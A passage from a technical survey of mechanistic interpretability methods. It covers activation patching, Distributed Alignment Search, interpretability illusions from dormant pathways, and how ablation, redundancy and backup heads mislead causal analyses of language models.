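Whole vectors do seem to hold the letter. When the recipient prompt swaps only the letters and the researchers match states by content, the two states come after the same colour on the same line and differ only in the letter. Patching them recovered the donor's answer completely in Llama and about three-quarters of the way in Qwen. The line break therefore appears to hold both a mark of correctness and a letter, in different directions of the same vector.

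When the recipient exchanges the contents, matching by content works much better for whole vectors in Llama, while matching by letter works better in Qwen. Wong and colleagues suggest that Llama's states depend more on the content around them. Using new letters in the donor, such as P through S, would make the experiment easier to interpret, because moving the mark would then produce a letter from the recipient, while moving the letter would produce one that the recipient doesn't contain.

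### When two changes predict the same output

A donor may safely change two variables, as the story with tea did when it changed both the order and the drinks. The trouble starts when both changes lead to the same output. Mueller and colleagues ran into this in their search for the carry variable in two-digit addition. Some of their donors differed from the recipient in the carry but kept the other digits of the calculation as similar as possible. That seems like good experimental control, but compare it with a donor of unrelated numbers:

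| Recipient | Donor | Carry moved | Tens digit of the answer moved | Whole answer moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 + 75 = 92 | 11 + 71 = 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| 17 + 25 = 42 | 30 + 47 = 77 | 32 | 72 | 77 |

With closely matched donors, the carry seemed to appear at the last token in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B. With randomly chosen donors, the same search failed completely. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the patch had probably moved the tens digit of the answer instead of the carry. Matching the prompts so closely had made the tens digit change exactly when the carry did, so the search could not distinguish the carry from the digit that results from it.

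Logit difference makes this problem worse because it reduces the outcome to one number. If Wang and colleagues had used only the donor that reversed both signals, they would have seen the score drop from 3.55 to −3.16 without knowing how much of the drop came from the name. They could separate the two effects because they crossed the variables, so some donors reversed only one signal.

Another solution is to use a separate donor for each variable. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) does this with prompts about objects in boxes, patching only the attention patterns of a group of heads. One donor tests whether the patch moves content. If the heads only choose where to read, patching should not make this donor's object, "egg", more likely. The other donor requires the model to read from a different position, where the recipient has "rabbit". Patching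 from it raised the logit of "rabbit" by 6.79, as expected if the heads pass on a pointer. The second test is more informative because attention weights can't by themselves carry a new word into the prompt.

### One location with both roles

Even good prompts won't always put a pointer and its payload at different tokens. *Written as a Record, Read as an Address* (2026) examines the keys and values that Llama-3.1-8B stores at a token naming an operand, the quantity that an operation will use. Transplanting this stored state in layers 12 to 15 redirects what the model reads, and overwriting it lowers accuracy on the operation by 0.75. The state also encodes the operand's value, but the original model hardly uses that copy of the value.

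After further training, however, transplanting the state at this one token made three versions of the model return the donor's operand value in 47% to 56% of cases. Overwriting the state still lowered accuracy by 0.50 to 0.66 when the description of the operation was visible, so it still served as an address. A table of roles would list this location only as part of the routing for the original model, but also as holding a payload for the trained versions. A low score in the payload column can therefore mean that no later component reads a payload that is present.

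## Testing subspaces within one location

One activation can hold both a pointer and a payload, as the stored state at the operand token does in Llama-3.1-8B. Patching the whole vector then moves both, so the test can't isolate the pointer's effect. If the recipient's vector contains "second" and "coffee" and the donor's contains "first" and "tea", a cleaner test would replace "second" with "first" and leave "coffee" in place. This is possible only if the pointer and the payload occupy different subspaces. Those subspaces may not line up with individual numbers in the vector, so the researcher has to search for them.

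### Distributed Alignment Search

The tiny network that Geiger and colleagues built to compute "p and q" shows the problem on a small scale. Its two hidden units are

$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q$$

and it outputs "true" when their sum exceeds 1.8. Each unit mixes both inputs, which is why the hypothesis that $h_1$ stands for p failed in one of the sixteen swaps. Rotating the pair of numbers by 20 degrees undoes the mixing, so that the first rotated coordinate equals p and the second equals q.

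In the swap that failed, the recipient (p false, q true) had the hidden state (−0.34, 0.94), and the donor (both true) had (0.60, 1.28). Replacing the recipient's $h_1$ with the donor's gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the network outputs "false". Replacing the first rotated coordinate instead and rotating back gives (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88, so the network outputs "true", as the algorithm predicts. With this rotation, all sixteen swaps agree with the algorithm.

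In a language model, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) learns it by trial and error:

1. The researcher picks a location, writes down an algorithm with a named variable (the position of the right drink, say), and chooses a number of dimensions, $k$.
2. For many pairs of recipient and donor prompts, the algorithm supplies the answer that should follow if only that variable took the donor's value.
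3. The model runs on both prompts. A rotation matrix $R$ turns both activation vectors, the donor's first $k$ rotated numbers replace the recipient's, and the inverse rotation turns the result back.
4. The model finishes the recipient run from this patched vector, and the loss is low if it gives the algorithm's answer a high probability.
5. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ to reduce the loss, while the model's own weights stay fixed.
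6. On pairs that played no part in training, the researcher counts how often the patched model gives the algorithm's answer. This is the interchange intervention accuracy.

If $D$ is a diagonal matrix with $k$ ones followed by zeros, the patched vector and the training loss over $N$ pairs are

$$h' = R^{\top}\big[(I - D)\,R\,h_{\text{recipient}} + D\,R\,h_{\text{donor}}\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}(R) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p\,(c_n \mid x_n, h'_n)$$

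where $x_n$ is the recipient prompt and $c_n$ is the answer that the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues tried several values of $k$ by hand. A later version of the method, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces, learns the size of the subspace along with the rotation.

The last step matters because a search with this much freedom can fit its training pairs by chance. Geiger and colleagues' tables give accuracy on the training data. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes the stricter practice of scoring the trained rotation on held-out interventions.

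Even a perfect score doesn't fully identify what a subspace encodes. Geiger and colleagues studied a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, using pairs that differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". In 100% of swaps, a subspace at layer 9 behaved like a variable for whether the first word implies the second. But when they searched inside that subspace, it split almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word, so it encoded the words needed to compute the relation rather than the relation itself. In a different network, which checks whether two pairs of objects match, the same search inside the "these two are equal" subspace did no better than chance, so that network does seem to store the relation.

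### A value slot and two routers

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) applied DAS to prompts in which a belief conflicts with a fact, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model should continue "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue", and "In fact the cup is" with "red". They randomised the order of the two clauses so that the model could not succeed by always repeating the latest colour. They call belief and reality "frames", and they looked for one subspace that holds the colour and another that selects the frame.

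Steele and colleagues started at what they call the value token. They trained a subspace so that swapping it changed the answer to the belief question to the donor's colour, then applied the same subspace to the reality question. It moved the reality answer by 89 to 95% as much as it moved the belief answer. The reverse transfer was about as strong, although one direction in OLMo-2 reached only 85%. A random subspace in OLMo-2 reached 3%. A subspace that held "what Anna believes" should not have changed the reality answer. This one appears to hold a colour regardless of whether it belongs to a belief or to reality, and they call it a value slot. It also seems not to matter whether the text states the belief or the model must infer it from what a character saw. In base models, subspaces for these two kinds of belief controlled each other at 74 to 97% of their own range.

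The value slot, the subspace that controls the colour, contains only part of the information at that token. The frame (whether a clause describes a belief or reality) is easy to decode there, but the value slot doesn't capture it. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe on the colour words told belief clauses from reality clauses with 100% accuracy in layers 1 to 28.

To find what does select it, Steele and colleagues moved to the last token of the question. They took their donor states from separate prompts about a different object in a different colour, such as "Ben believes the bowl is green". Patching a subspace from this donor into a question that the model answers with the real colour, red, has three possible results:

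| What the patch moves | Answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | red |
| The donor's colour | green |
| The choice of frame | blue |

Each model answered with the recipient's believed colour, never the donor's colour, in all 90 of its test cases. Patching from a donor about reality switched belief answers to the recipient's real colour, again in every case. Steele and colleagues call the two subspaces the belief router and the reality router.

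They then checked whether each router could do the other's job. Leakage is the effect of the wrong router as a share of the right router's effect, after subtracting the effect of a random subspace from both:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{wrong router} - \text{random}}{\text{right router} - \text{random}}$$

If the right router changes every answer, the wrong one changes 20%, and a random one changes 4%, leakage is 0.16/0.96, or about 0.17. Before running the replications on Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, Steele and colleagues decided to count leakage of up to 0.30 as a dissociation. Leakage was 0.00 in both directions in Mistral, and 0.01 and 0.00 in OLMo-2. In Qwen2.5-14B it was 0.16 for the belief router and 0.01 for the reality router. The highest figure in their tables is 0.20, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, though in the text they report values up to 0.28 in additional Qwen runs. They set the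 threshold after the Qwen runs, so it was fixed in advance only for Mistral and OLMo-2, which were both well below it.

Patching a subspace can have an effect even if that subspace plays no role in ordinary runs. Steele and colleagues therefore removed each router from otherwise unaltered runs by setting its component of the vector to zero (projection ablation).

| Model | Belief questions answered correctly | Reality questions answered correctly |
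|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 95.6% → 0% | 100% → 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% → 0% | 77% → 2% |

Removing a mismatched router or a random subspace of the same size had little effect. The answers also moved toward the competing colour, which is more informative than a general loss of accuracy.

One control inserts "belief" into a question that already asks about a belief, which should change nothing if the belief router only selects a frame. The control failed in Qwen, where the insertion partly disrupted the answer. Steele and colleagues describe this as a problem with Qwen alone in their limitations section, but report in their appendix that the control fails on every model. In both places, they treat the test as uninformative for Mistral, where preservation scored 0.667, against 0.633 for a random patch. They attribute the Qwen failure to donor prompts that leave the model in slightly unusual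 states. They may be right, but then the patches insert something besides the frame, which could also contribute to the perfect flip rates.

They also didn't test the query-key path. They suggest that their router may be close to the pointer in a lookback, but they patched only the residual stream. They say that showing the two are the same would take a test on queries and keys. Without that test, the evidence doesn't show that the subspace changes where a later head attends. The last token might already hold both colours by that layer, and the router subspace might affect only which one reaches the output.

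Different parts of a model can also read the same value. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B a sorting rule that sends blue and green things to Anna, and red and brown things to Ben. They trained one subspace to change the colour the model reports and another to change the person it names.

| Subspace | Reported colour changes | Named person changes |
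|---|---|---|
| Trained on the colour | 100% | 0% |
| Trained on the person | 32% | 100% |

Because of this crossover, a researcher who found the first subspace and called it "the colour" would wrongly predict that changing it changes what the model infers from the colour. The result is weaker in Falcon3-3B, where changing the colour subspace also changed the person in 49% of cases. The second subspace may hold only which group the colour belongs to, which is all the rule needs, rather than a second copy of the colour. The smaller figures are hard to interpret without a matched random baseline, since in another experiment in the same paper, intervening on a random direction changed the answer 58% of the time.

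### A patch that wakes a dormant pathway

A learned subspace can change the answer exactly as predicted without holding the variable that the model normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda demonstrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that simply copies its input. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers and adds them up with fixed weights:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

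The third number carries the signal. The first varies with the input but does not affect the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Suppose the recipient's input is 1 and the donor's is 3, and we patch along the diagonal between the first two directions, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The donor's component along $v$ is larger than the recipient's by $2/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $(2/\sqrt{2})\,v = (1, 1, 0)$.

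| Patch | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First direction | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second direction | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second directions, separately but together | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Diagonal of the first and second | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |
| Third direction | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |

Patching the disconnected direction or the dormant direction alone has no effect, but patching along their diagonal produces the donor's output, just as patching the true signal does. This happens because the donor and recipient differ along the disconnected direction, and the diagonal patch writes half of that difference into the dormant direction.

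Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. In the Mary-and-John circuit, the layer-8 MLP sits between the S-Inhibition heads, which send the position signal, and the name-copying heads, but it contributes almost nothing to the task. Its 3,072 hidden activations pass through a matrix with 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of the hidden space have no effect on the rest of the model. They used DAS to find one direction in this MLP, and one in the residual stream after layer 8, that would reverse the position signal when patched. The figures show how much of the logit difference each patch removed. A figure above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

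| Patch | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

Inside the MLP, removing the part of the direction that nothing reads also removes most of the effect, and patching the whole activation slightly helps the model do the task. In the residual stream, all three patches work. Every part of that stream is connected to some later component, so Makelov and colleagues instead removed the part of the direction that does not affect the queries of the three main name-copying heads.

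The MLP result could also mean that the layer contains two subspaces that both carry the position and normally cancel out, in which case the patch would have separated two real signals. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because they found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. However, their argument depends on treating an MLP as a meaningful unit. In the toy network, rotating the coordinates makes the illusory direction look like the true one.

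The illusion may also explain Hase and colleagues' finding that causal tracing barely predicts where edits succeed. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues could closely imitate ROME's edits by changing the activation along a single direction in an MLP, and the effect vanished once they removed the disconnected part of that direction. An edit could therefore work by activating a dormant pathway, even if the layer doesn't store the fact.

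### Alignments that fit almost anything

DAS uses a rotation, which is a linear map, but the general definition of causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS, allows any reversible map between the network's state and the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this freedom makes the test uninformative. Under fairly mild conditions, including that no layer loses information about the input, any algorithm can be perfectly aligned with any network that solves the task. This is possible because a sufficiently flexible map can compute the variable itself and select a hidden state that produces the desired answer.

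Such maps can also be learned in practice. For the Mary-and-John task, Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that records which of two word orders a sentence has. Flexible non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy in Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's ability much more closely.

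That is only a weak reason to prefer linear maps. Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument, and even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. In 2023, Geiger and colleagues had seen a milder version of the problem when they ran DAS on random networks that performed at chance. DAS gained no accuracy in small networks, but it did once the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input. A linear search may also miss anything the model stores non-linearly.

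It helps to test a flexible map on names it wasn't trained on. The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, and a map that works by memorising names should fail on new ones. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. The flexible maps did pass a much easier test, which used held-out prompts with the same names as in training.

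### States the model never produces

A whole-vector patch inserts a state that the model produced at the same location in another run. A subspace patch combines parts of the donor and recipient vectors into a new vector that the model may never produce itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple geometric example in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. If a model's natural states fill a circle of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. They prove that swapping coordinates will eventually produce a point outside any shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also measured departures from natural states in three common methods, including the version of DAS that learns its subspace's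 size.

Some departures are harmless because later layers don't use the unusual part, or depend only on whether a number is positive or negative, so the model behaves as it would with a natural state. Others activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways. In one of their examples, a small network assigns an input to class A if the network's score is above zero. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B input moves it into class A. But for one of the two kinds of class B input, the whole score then comes from a hidden unit that is inactive for every natural example of either class. The intervention changes the classification as intended, but it doesn't show how the network normally recognises class A.

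The damage can also go unnoticed if the patch is tested in only one context. When Grant and colleagues extended this network with a signal from the surrounding context, the same patch still gave class A while the signal was below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1, the answer switched to a third class, which a signal of that strength would never have caused by itself.

To address this, Grant and colleagues add a second term to the DAS loss. For each patch, they average natural states that have the variable values the patched state is supposed to have, and penalise the patched state's distance from that average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought patched states closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task, they used the penalty alone and applied it only within the learned subspaces. The average departure fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned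 rotation worked better on classes outside its training set. They say that a smaller departure doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and they have no general way to identify the harmful cases.

### Matching controls to objections

| Objection | Controls that address it | Controls that don't |
|---|---|---|
| The map computed the variable itself | Linear maps; test prompts with new names; the same search on an untrained model | Familiar names in new combinations; a random subspace |
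| The patch woke a dormant pathway | Removing the disconnected part; patching the whole component; checking what later heads read | New test prompts; a random subspace; ablating the subspace |
| The patched state never occurs naturally | Comparing patched and natural states; patching in the value already there; varying the context | High accuracy; a threshold fixed in advance |

A random subspace shows how much any change of that size would disturb the answer. It is a weak baseline for a learned subspace, because DAS searches a huge number of directions and keeps the most effective. Repeating the whole search on a network with random weights gives a baseline with the same advantage. Fixing a threshold in advance stops researchers from changing it after they see the results, but a dormant pathway can meet the threshold as easily as one the model normally uses.

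Testing on new prompts doesn't reveal dormant pathways either. Makelov and colleagues tested their MLP direction on names, objects, places and sentence templates not used to train it, and the illusion remained. They did find that training on only a few names led to overfitting, and the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* reports that the illusion is strongest in small datasets.

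The projection ablation by Steele and colleagues is not conclusive evidence that the routers lie on the model's normal pathway, because ablation can make a direction that the network never uses look necessary. In the toy network, removing the illusory diagonal from the ordinary state (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. The ablation activates the dormant direction, just as the patch did. A better defence of the belief study is that it patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely. Its linear maps and its dissociation between routers also make an accidental fit less plausible. But its test prompts were new combinations from a small set of templates, and because the preservation control failed, the objection about unnatural states remains open.

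The missing query-key test has a precedent in GPT-2. Makelov and colleagues calculated which direction in the residual stream most strongly shifts the name-copying heads' attention from one name to the other. DAS had learned a direction from the model's answers alone, and its cosine similarity with the calculated direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They also confirmed that the earlier heads that send the position signal write to the learned direction. An equivalent test for the belief router would be to find the heads that fetch the colour, patch the router, and see whether their attention moves from "red" to "blue".

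## When redundancy hides a route or its content

A dissociation relies on a spared task as much as on an impaired one. When a task survives damage to a component, the result shows only that the rest of the system can manage without that component, not that the component normally plays no role in the task. Llama-2-7B still copied English words after Feucht and colleagues ablated its token-copying heads, and also after they ablated its concept-copying heads. If a spared task meant an unused component, these results would imply that the intact model used neither set of heads to copy those words.

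### Two routes, either of which is enough

Suppose a model adds the outputs of two routes and answers "Mary" if the total is positive and "John" if it is negative. The numbers below follow a construction in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026).

| Run | Route 1 | Route 2 | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | 1 | 1 | 2 | Mary |
| Recipient | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | John |
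| Recipient, route 1 removed | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | John |
| Recipient, route 1 patched from the donor | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Mary |
| Recipient, both routes removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither |

Removing either route leaves the answer unchanged, while patching either one flips it. Each route would therefore seem dispensable to a researcher who only ablated, but decisive to one who only patched. Nothing in this model adapts when a route is removed. The removal does move the total from −1 to −0.5, so measuring logit difference would reveal a loss that accuracy misses. But if the model used whichever output was stronger, instead of adding them, removing one route wouldn't change the total either.

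Khemais proves that the two interventions depend on different quantities. Let $\alpha_i(x)$ be the activity of route $i$ on prompt $x$, and let $\beta_i$ be how far one unit of that activity moves the total. Then

$$\text{patching effect} = \beta_i\,[\alpha_i(x_{\text{donor}}) - \alpha_i(x_{\text{recipient}})], \qquad \text{ablation effect} = -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_{\text{recipient}})$$

Patching measures how much the route's output differs between the two prompts, and ablation measures the output's level in the recipient. In the table, $\beta_i$ is 1, so patching has an effect of 1.5 and ablation has an effect of 0.5, and only a change of more than 1 flips the answer. Neither effect limits the other. Patching a route that output −0.5 on both prompts would have no effect, but removing it would shift the total by 0.5. So a patch can be sufficient to flip the answer when the route isn't necessary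 for the original one, and the reverse can happen too.

Khemais found a similar mismatch in a small transformer trained to look up values by their keys. A marker in the prompt showed whether the key was given directly or in coded form. Patching one MLP in the first layer had a median recovery of 1.04 and flipped 85% of answers. After Khemais ablated the weights feeding the same site, the model still got 57% of answers right. This contrast is weaker than the one in the table, since the model got 43% wrong.

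Khemais treats the recovery above 1 as a sign of redundancy, which seems doubtful. In the table, patching one route recovers only half of the difference between the runs. In a purely additive model, one patch can overshoot the donor run's score only if other parts of the model push the score the opposite way.

In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) then looked for the mismatch in a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using five pairs of name-completion prompts like the Mary-and-John ones. For each pair, Khemais searched all 364 attention heads and MLPs and picked six sites to patch together. The gap is the absolute difference between the recovery from patching these sites and the effect of zeroing them in the donor's own run.

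| Names | Patching recovery | Gap between patching and ablation | Difference between prompts that survived ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 1.000 | 0.678 | 24.5% |
| Alice and Bob | 0.963 | 0.489 | 22.4% |
| Sarah and Tom | 0.999 | 0.546 | 16.8% |
| Anna and Mike | 1.000 | 0.852 | 76.1% |
| Lucy and Sam | 0.673 | 0.224 | 39.6% |

The two interventions gave different results in every case. For Anna and Mike, patching the six sites fully reproduced the donor's score, but zeroing those sites on both prompts left three-quarters of the difference between the prompts. Something else in the model must also distinguish the two prompts.

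Khemais calls the results mixed. These gaps show that the two operations differ in practice, but they don't confirm the formula, because the theory doesn't predict how large the gaps should be. The formula also omits how later components in a real model respond to the researcher's changes.

### Backup heads

In GPT-2 small, later components do react to ablation. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the main name-copying heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated their path-patching search in the ablated model and found other heads that now directly affected the answer. They named the eight strongest Backup Name Mover Heads. In the intact model, four of these behave much like the main heads. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names, one attends more to the first "John", and one seems to copy the subject of the clause.

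Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the takeover on their own prompts. Ablating the three main heads lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backup heads at their outputs from the intact model during this ablation lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so the rise in their output had been helping to preserve the right answer. Ablating the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

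Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, can't be the whole explanation for the backups, although Wang and colleagues suspected it caused them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in language models trained without dropout. When they ablated one attention layer, another layer partly compensated.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the search to individual heads and to ordinary text instead of one task. It found compensation, or self-repair, in many of the later layers of several models. The amount varied between heads, and the process was imperfect and noisy, so a researcher can't correct an ablation score by adding back a standard amount.

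### Does damage only subtract?

Neuropsychologists assume subtractivity, meaning that damage can remove parts of a system but not add any. That assumption still holds in a narrow sense, since ablation adds no heads to GPT-2 and leaves the other heads' weights unchanged. But the damaged model's score is not the intact score minus the missing heads' contribution, because a compensating gain offsets most of the loss. The 5% drop is therefore a poor measure of how much the main heads normally contribute.

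Compensation can even produce a double dissociation. Suppose two heads contribute equally to two tasks, but the first has a backup only for Task II and the second has one only for Task I. Ablating the first head then harms only Task I, and ablating the second harms only Task II, although the intact model uses both heads for both tasks. Chater's example of writing on a blackboard and picking fruit has the same structure, with the left hand as the backup.

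Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components are not really on standby. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these neurons by degrees and measured how much each later unit $r$ supported the right verdict. The results fitted a straight line:

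$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 for the intact signal, −1 for the signal from the opposite version of the statement, and 0 for the point halfway between. For example, a unit with $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -3$ contributes −2 in the intact model, 1 when the core signal is neutral, and 4 when it is reversed. This unit would look like a backup that switches on after ablation, but it follows the same rule in all three cases. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight.

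Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the contributions at two values in between, with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. In GPT-2's name-copying circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

This is a better explanation than a special repair mechanism, at least for these cases. How widely the explanation applies is less clear, because the main experiments used one kind of question and units chosen for promoting or suppressing words about truth and falsity. A negative slope doesn't mean that a unit was lowering the right answer's lead before the ablation. GPT-2's eight backup heads together were already adding 0.57 to the right name's lead.

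### When zero and the average disagree

Zero ablation, mean ablation and patching all replace a component's activity with another value. In Khemais's additive model, inserting the value $v$ changes the total by $\beta_i\,[v - \alpha_i(x_{\text{recipient}})]$. The methods differ only in whether $v$ is zero, an average, or the value from a donor run.

Setting a neuron's activation to zero can exaggerate a signal instead of removing it. Suppose the activation is 6 for a true statement and 4 for the false version, so the neutral value is 5. The false version puts the activation 1 below neutral, and setting it to zero puts it 5 below, which gives later components a "false" signal five times as strong. Replacing the activation with its average over a balanced set of statements would insert a value close to 5. That works for the set as a whole, but individual pairs of statements have different midpoints,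 so even the average can leave a signal behind.

Zeroing a head's output and replacing it with its average can lead to opposite conclusions about the head. In Gemma 2 2B, one experiment measured a learned feature in layer 12, a direction in the residual stream that responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word. Zeroing the output of head 3 in that layer cut the feature's activity by 57%, which suggests that the head drives the feature. Replacing the output with its average raised the activity by 7%.

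Mean ablation may also mislead here. The average came from the same test sequences, all of which contained a repeat, so it may have preserved a "repeat" signal from the head. A fairer test would replace the head's output with its average over sequences without repeats, or with its output on one such sequence.

### Transplanting a message through a replaceable route

He and Wu (*Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, 2026) built small language models in which the researcher knows every route. The models contain separate modules that exchange messages through a shared channel, the workspace. One module can read who holds each object, and another can read where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the model has to combine these two kinds of information.

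In the recipient prompt, the football is with Jeff in the room, and Bill is at the hospital. In the donor prompt, the football is with Bill in the kitchen. He and Wu move the first module's message from the donor into the recipient. If the message doesn't affect the second module, the model answers "room". If the message contains the finished answer, the model answers "kitchen". If the message only identifies Bill, the second module retrieves his location from the recipient prompt, and the model answers "hospital". He and Wu call "hospital" the hybrid answer, and it is the result we would expect if the message is a pointer.

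They then gave two models a second route between the modules. During training they zeroed the workspace on a random half of the examples, so that the models learned to work without it. The table shows the results on 512 questions.

| Intervention | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers** | | |
| None | 364 | 363 |
| Workspace set to zero | 342 | 357 |
| Second route set to zero | 363 | 366 |
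| Both set to zero | 120 | 147 |
| Workspace replaced from another input | 268 | 279 |
| **New hybrid answers** | | |
| Donor's message transplanted | 76 | 134 |
| Random noise of matching size | 3 | 2 |

The models lost only 22 and 6 answers when the workspace was zeroed, so that test alone could easily have made the workspace seem unimportant. Transplanting its content produced 76 and 134 hybrid answers, which noise almost never did. When its content was replaced with content from another input, the models lost 96 and 84 answers. They had been trained to ignore an empty workspace, but not one that held plausible content about something else.

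He and Wu deliberately made the workspace replaceable, so their experiment shows that zero ablation can miss a working route, but not how often this happens. When they added the second route without zeroing the workspace during training, the models hardly used the second route.

They also checked how the message worked. For 305 of the 309 answers that the transplant changed, restoring the second module's original queries brought back the original answer, and inserting only the altered queries reproduced the new one. The message therefore acted by changing which fact the module looked up. Restoring the queries also undid transplants through the second route, so this test shows where the content acts but not which route delivered it.

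Ablation can greatly reduce a model's performance without showing what the ablated route carries. In another experiment, He and Wu compared two models that had no second route and differed only in their training data. Both answered almost every question correctly, and both failed without the workspace. After a transplant, one gave the donor's finished answer in 511 of 512 cases, while the other gave the hybrid answer in all 512. The first model's workspace therefore carried a payload and the second's carried a pointer, a difference that ablation did not reveal.

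### What to run after a null result

If an ablation has no effect and the researcher suspects a second route, the next step is to remove both. He and Wu's first model lost 22 answers with one route zeroed, 1 with the other zeroed, and 244 with both zeroed. A loss far above the sum of the separate losses is good evidence that each route could compensate for the other. Larger lesions do more damage anyway, so it helps to compare the result with random lesions of the same size and to check that the model still handles unrelated text.

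The next step is a transplant, with a noise control of matching size and a donor chosen so that the answer differs depending on whether the transplant moves a pointer, moves a payload or has no effect. Transplanting a single route can fail for the same reason as ablating a single route. Suppose each of the two routes in the toy model gives −1 in the recipient and 0.5 in the donor. Ablating one route leaves a total of −1, and transplanting one leaves −0.5, so the answer is "John" either way. Transplanting both gives 1, and the answer changes to "Mary".

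Sometimes the component really is unused. He and Wu trained two models in which one module could read all the facts, so nothing needed to pass through the broadcast that the modules shared. Neither zeroing this broadcast nor replacing it with a donor's throughout the computation changed any of 2,048 answers. Together, these results are much stronger evidence that the broadcast was unused than the zeroing result alone.

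If the researcher doesn't know where a second route might be, the search has to start again in the damaged model. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of each component in the intact model may not distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component, because ablating either one does nothing. Their method ablates each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and ranks candidates by how much their effect grows:

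$$\text{growth}_u = \text{effect of ablating } u \text{ after the lesion} - \text{effect of ablating } u \text{ before it}$$

On GPT-2's circuit, this ranking placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best score computed from the intact model alone did so 67% of the time. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the ranking depended on removing the right heads.

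The method is less precise elsewhere. Growth correlated positively with measured compensation in 11 of 12 tests across four kinds of mechanism, but the average correlation was only 0.12. Any heads it finds so need a further check, such as holding them after the lesion at the outputs they had in the intact model to see whether performance falls.

A backup found this way explains how the model could still do the task, but it doesn't show that the intact model was using the removed component. For GPT-2's main name-copying heads, that evidence came from path patching before the lesion, where replacing the heads' direct contribution to the output sharply lowered the logit difference.
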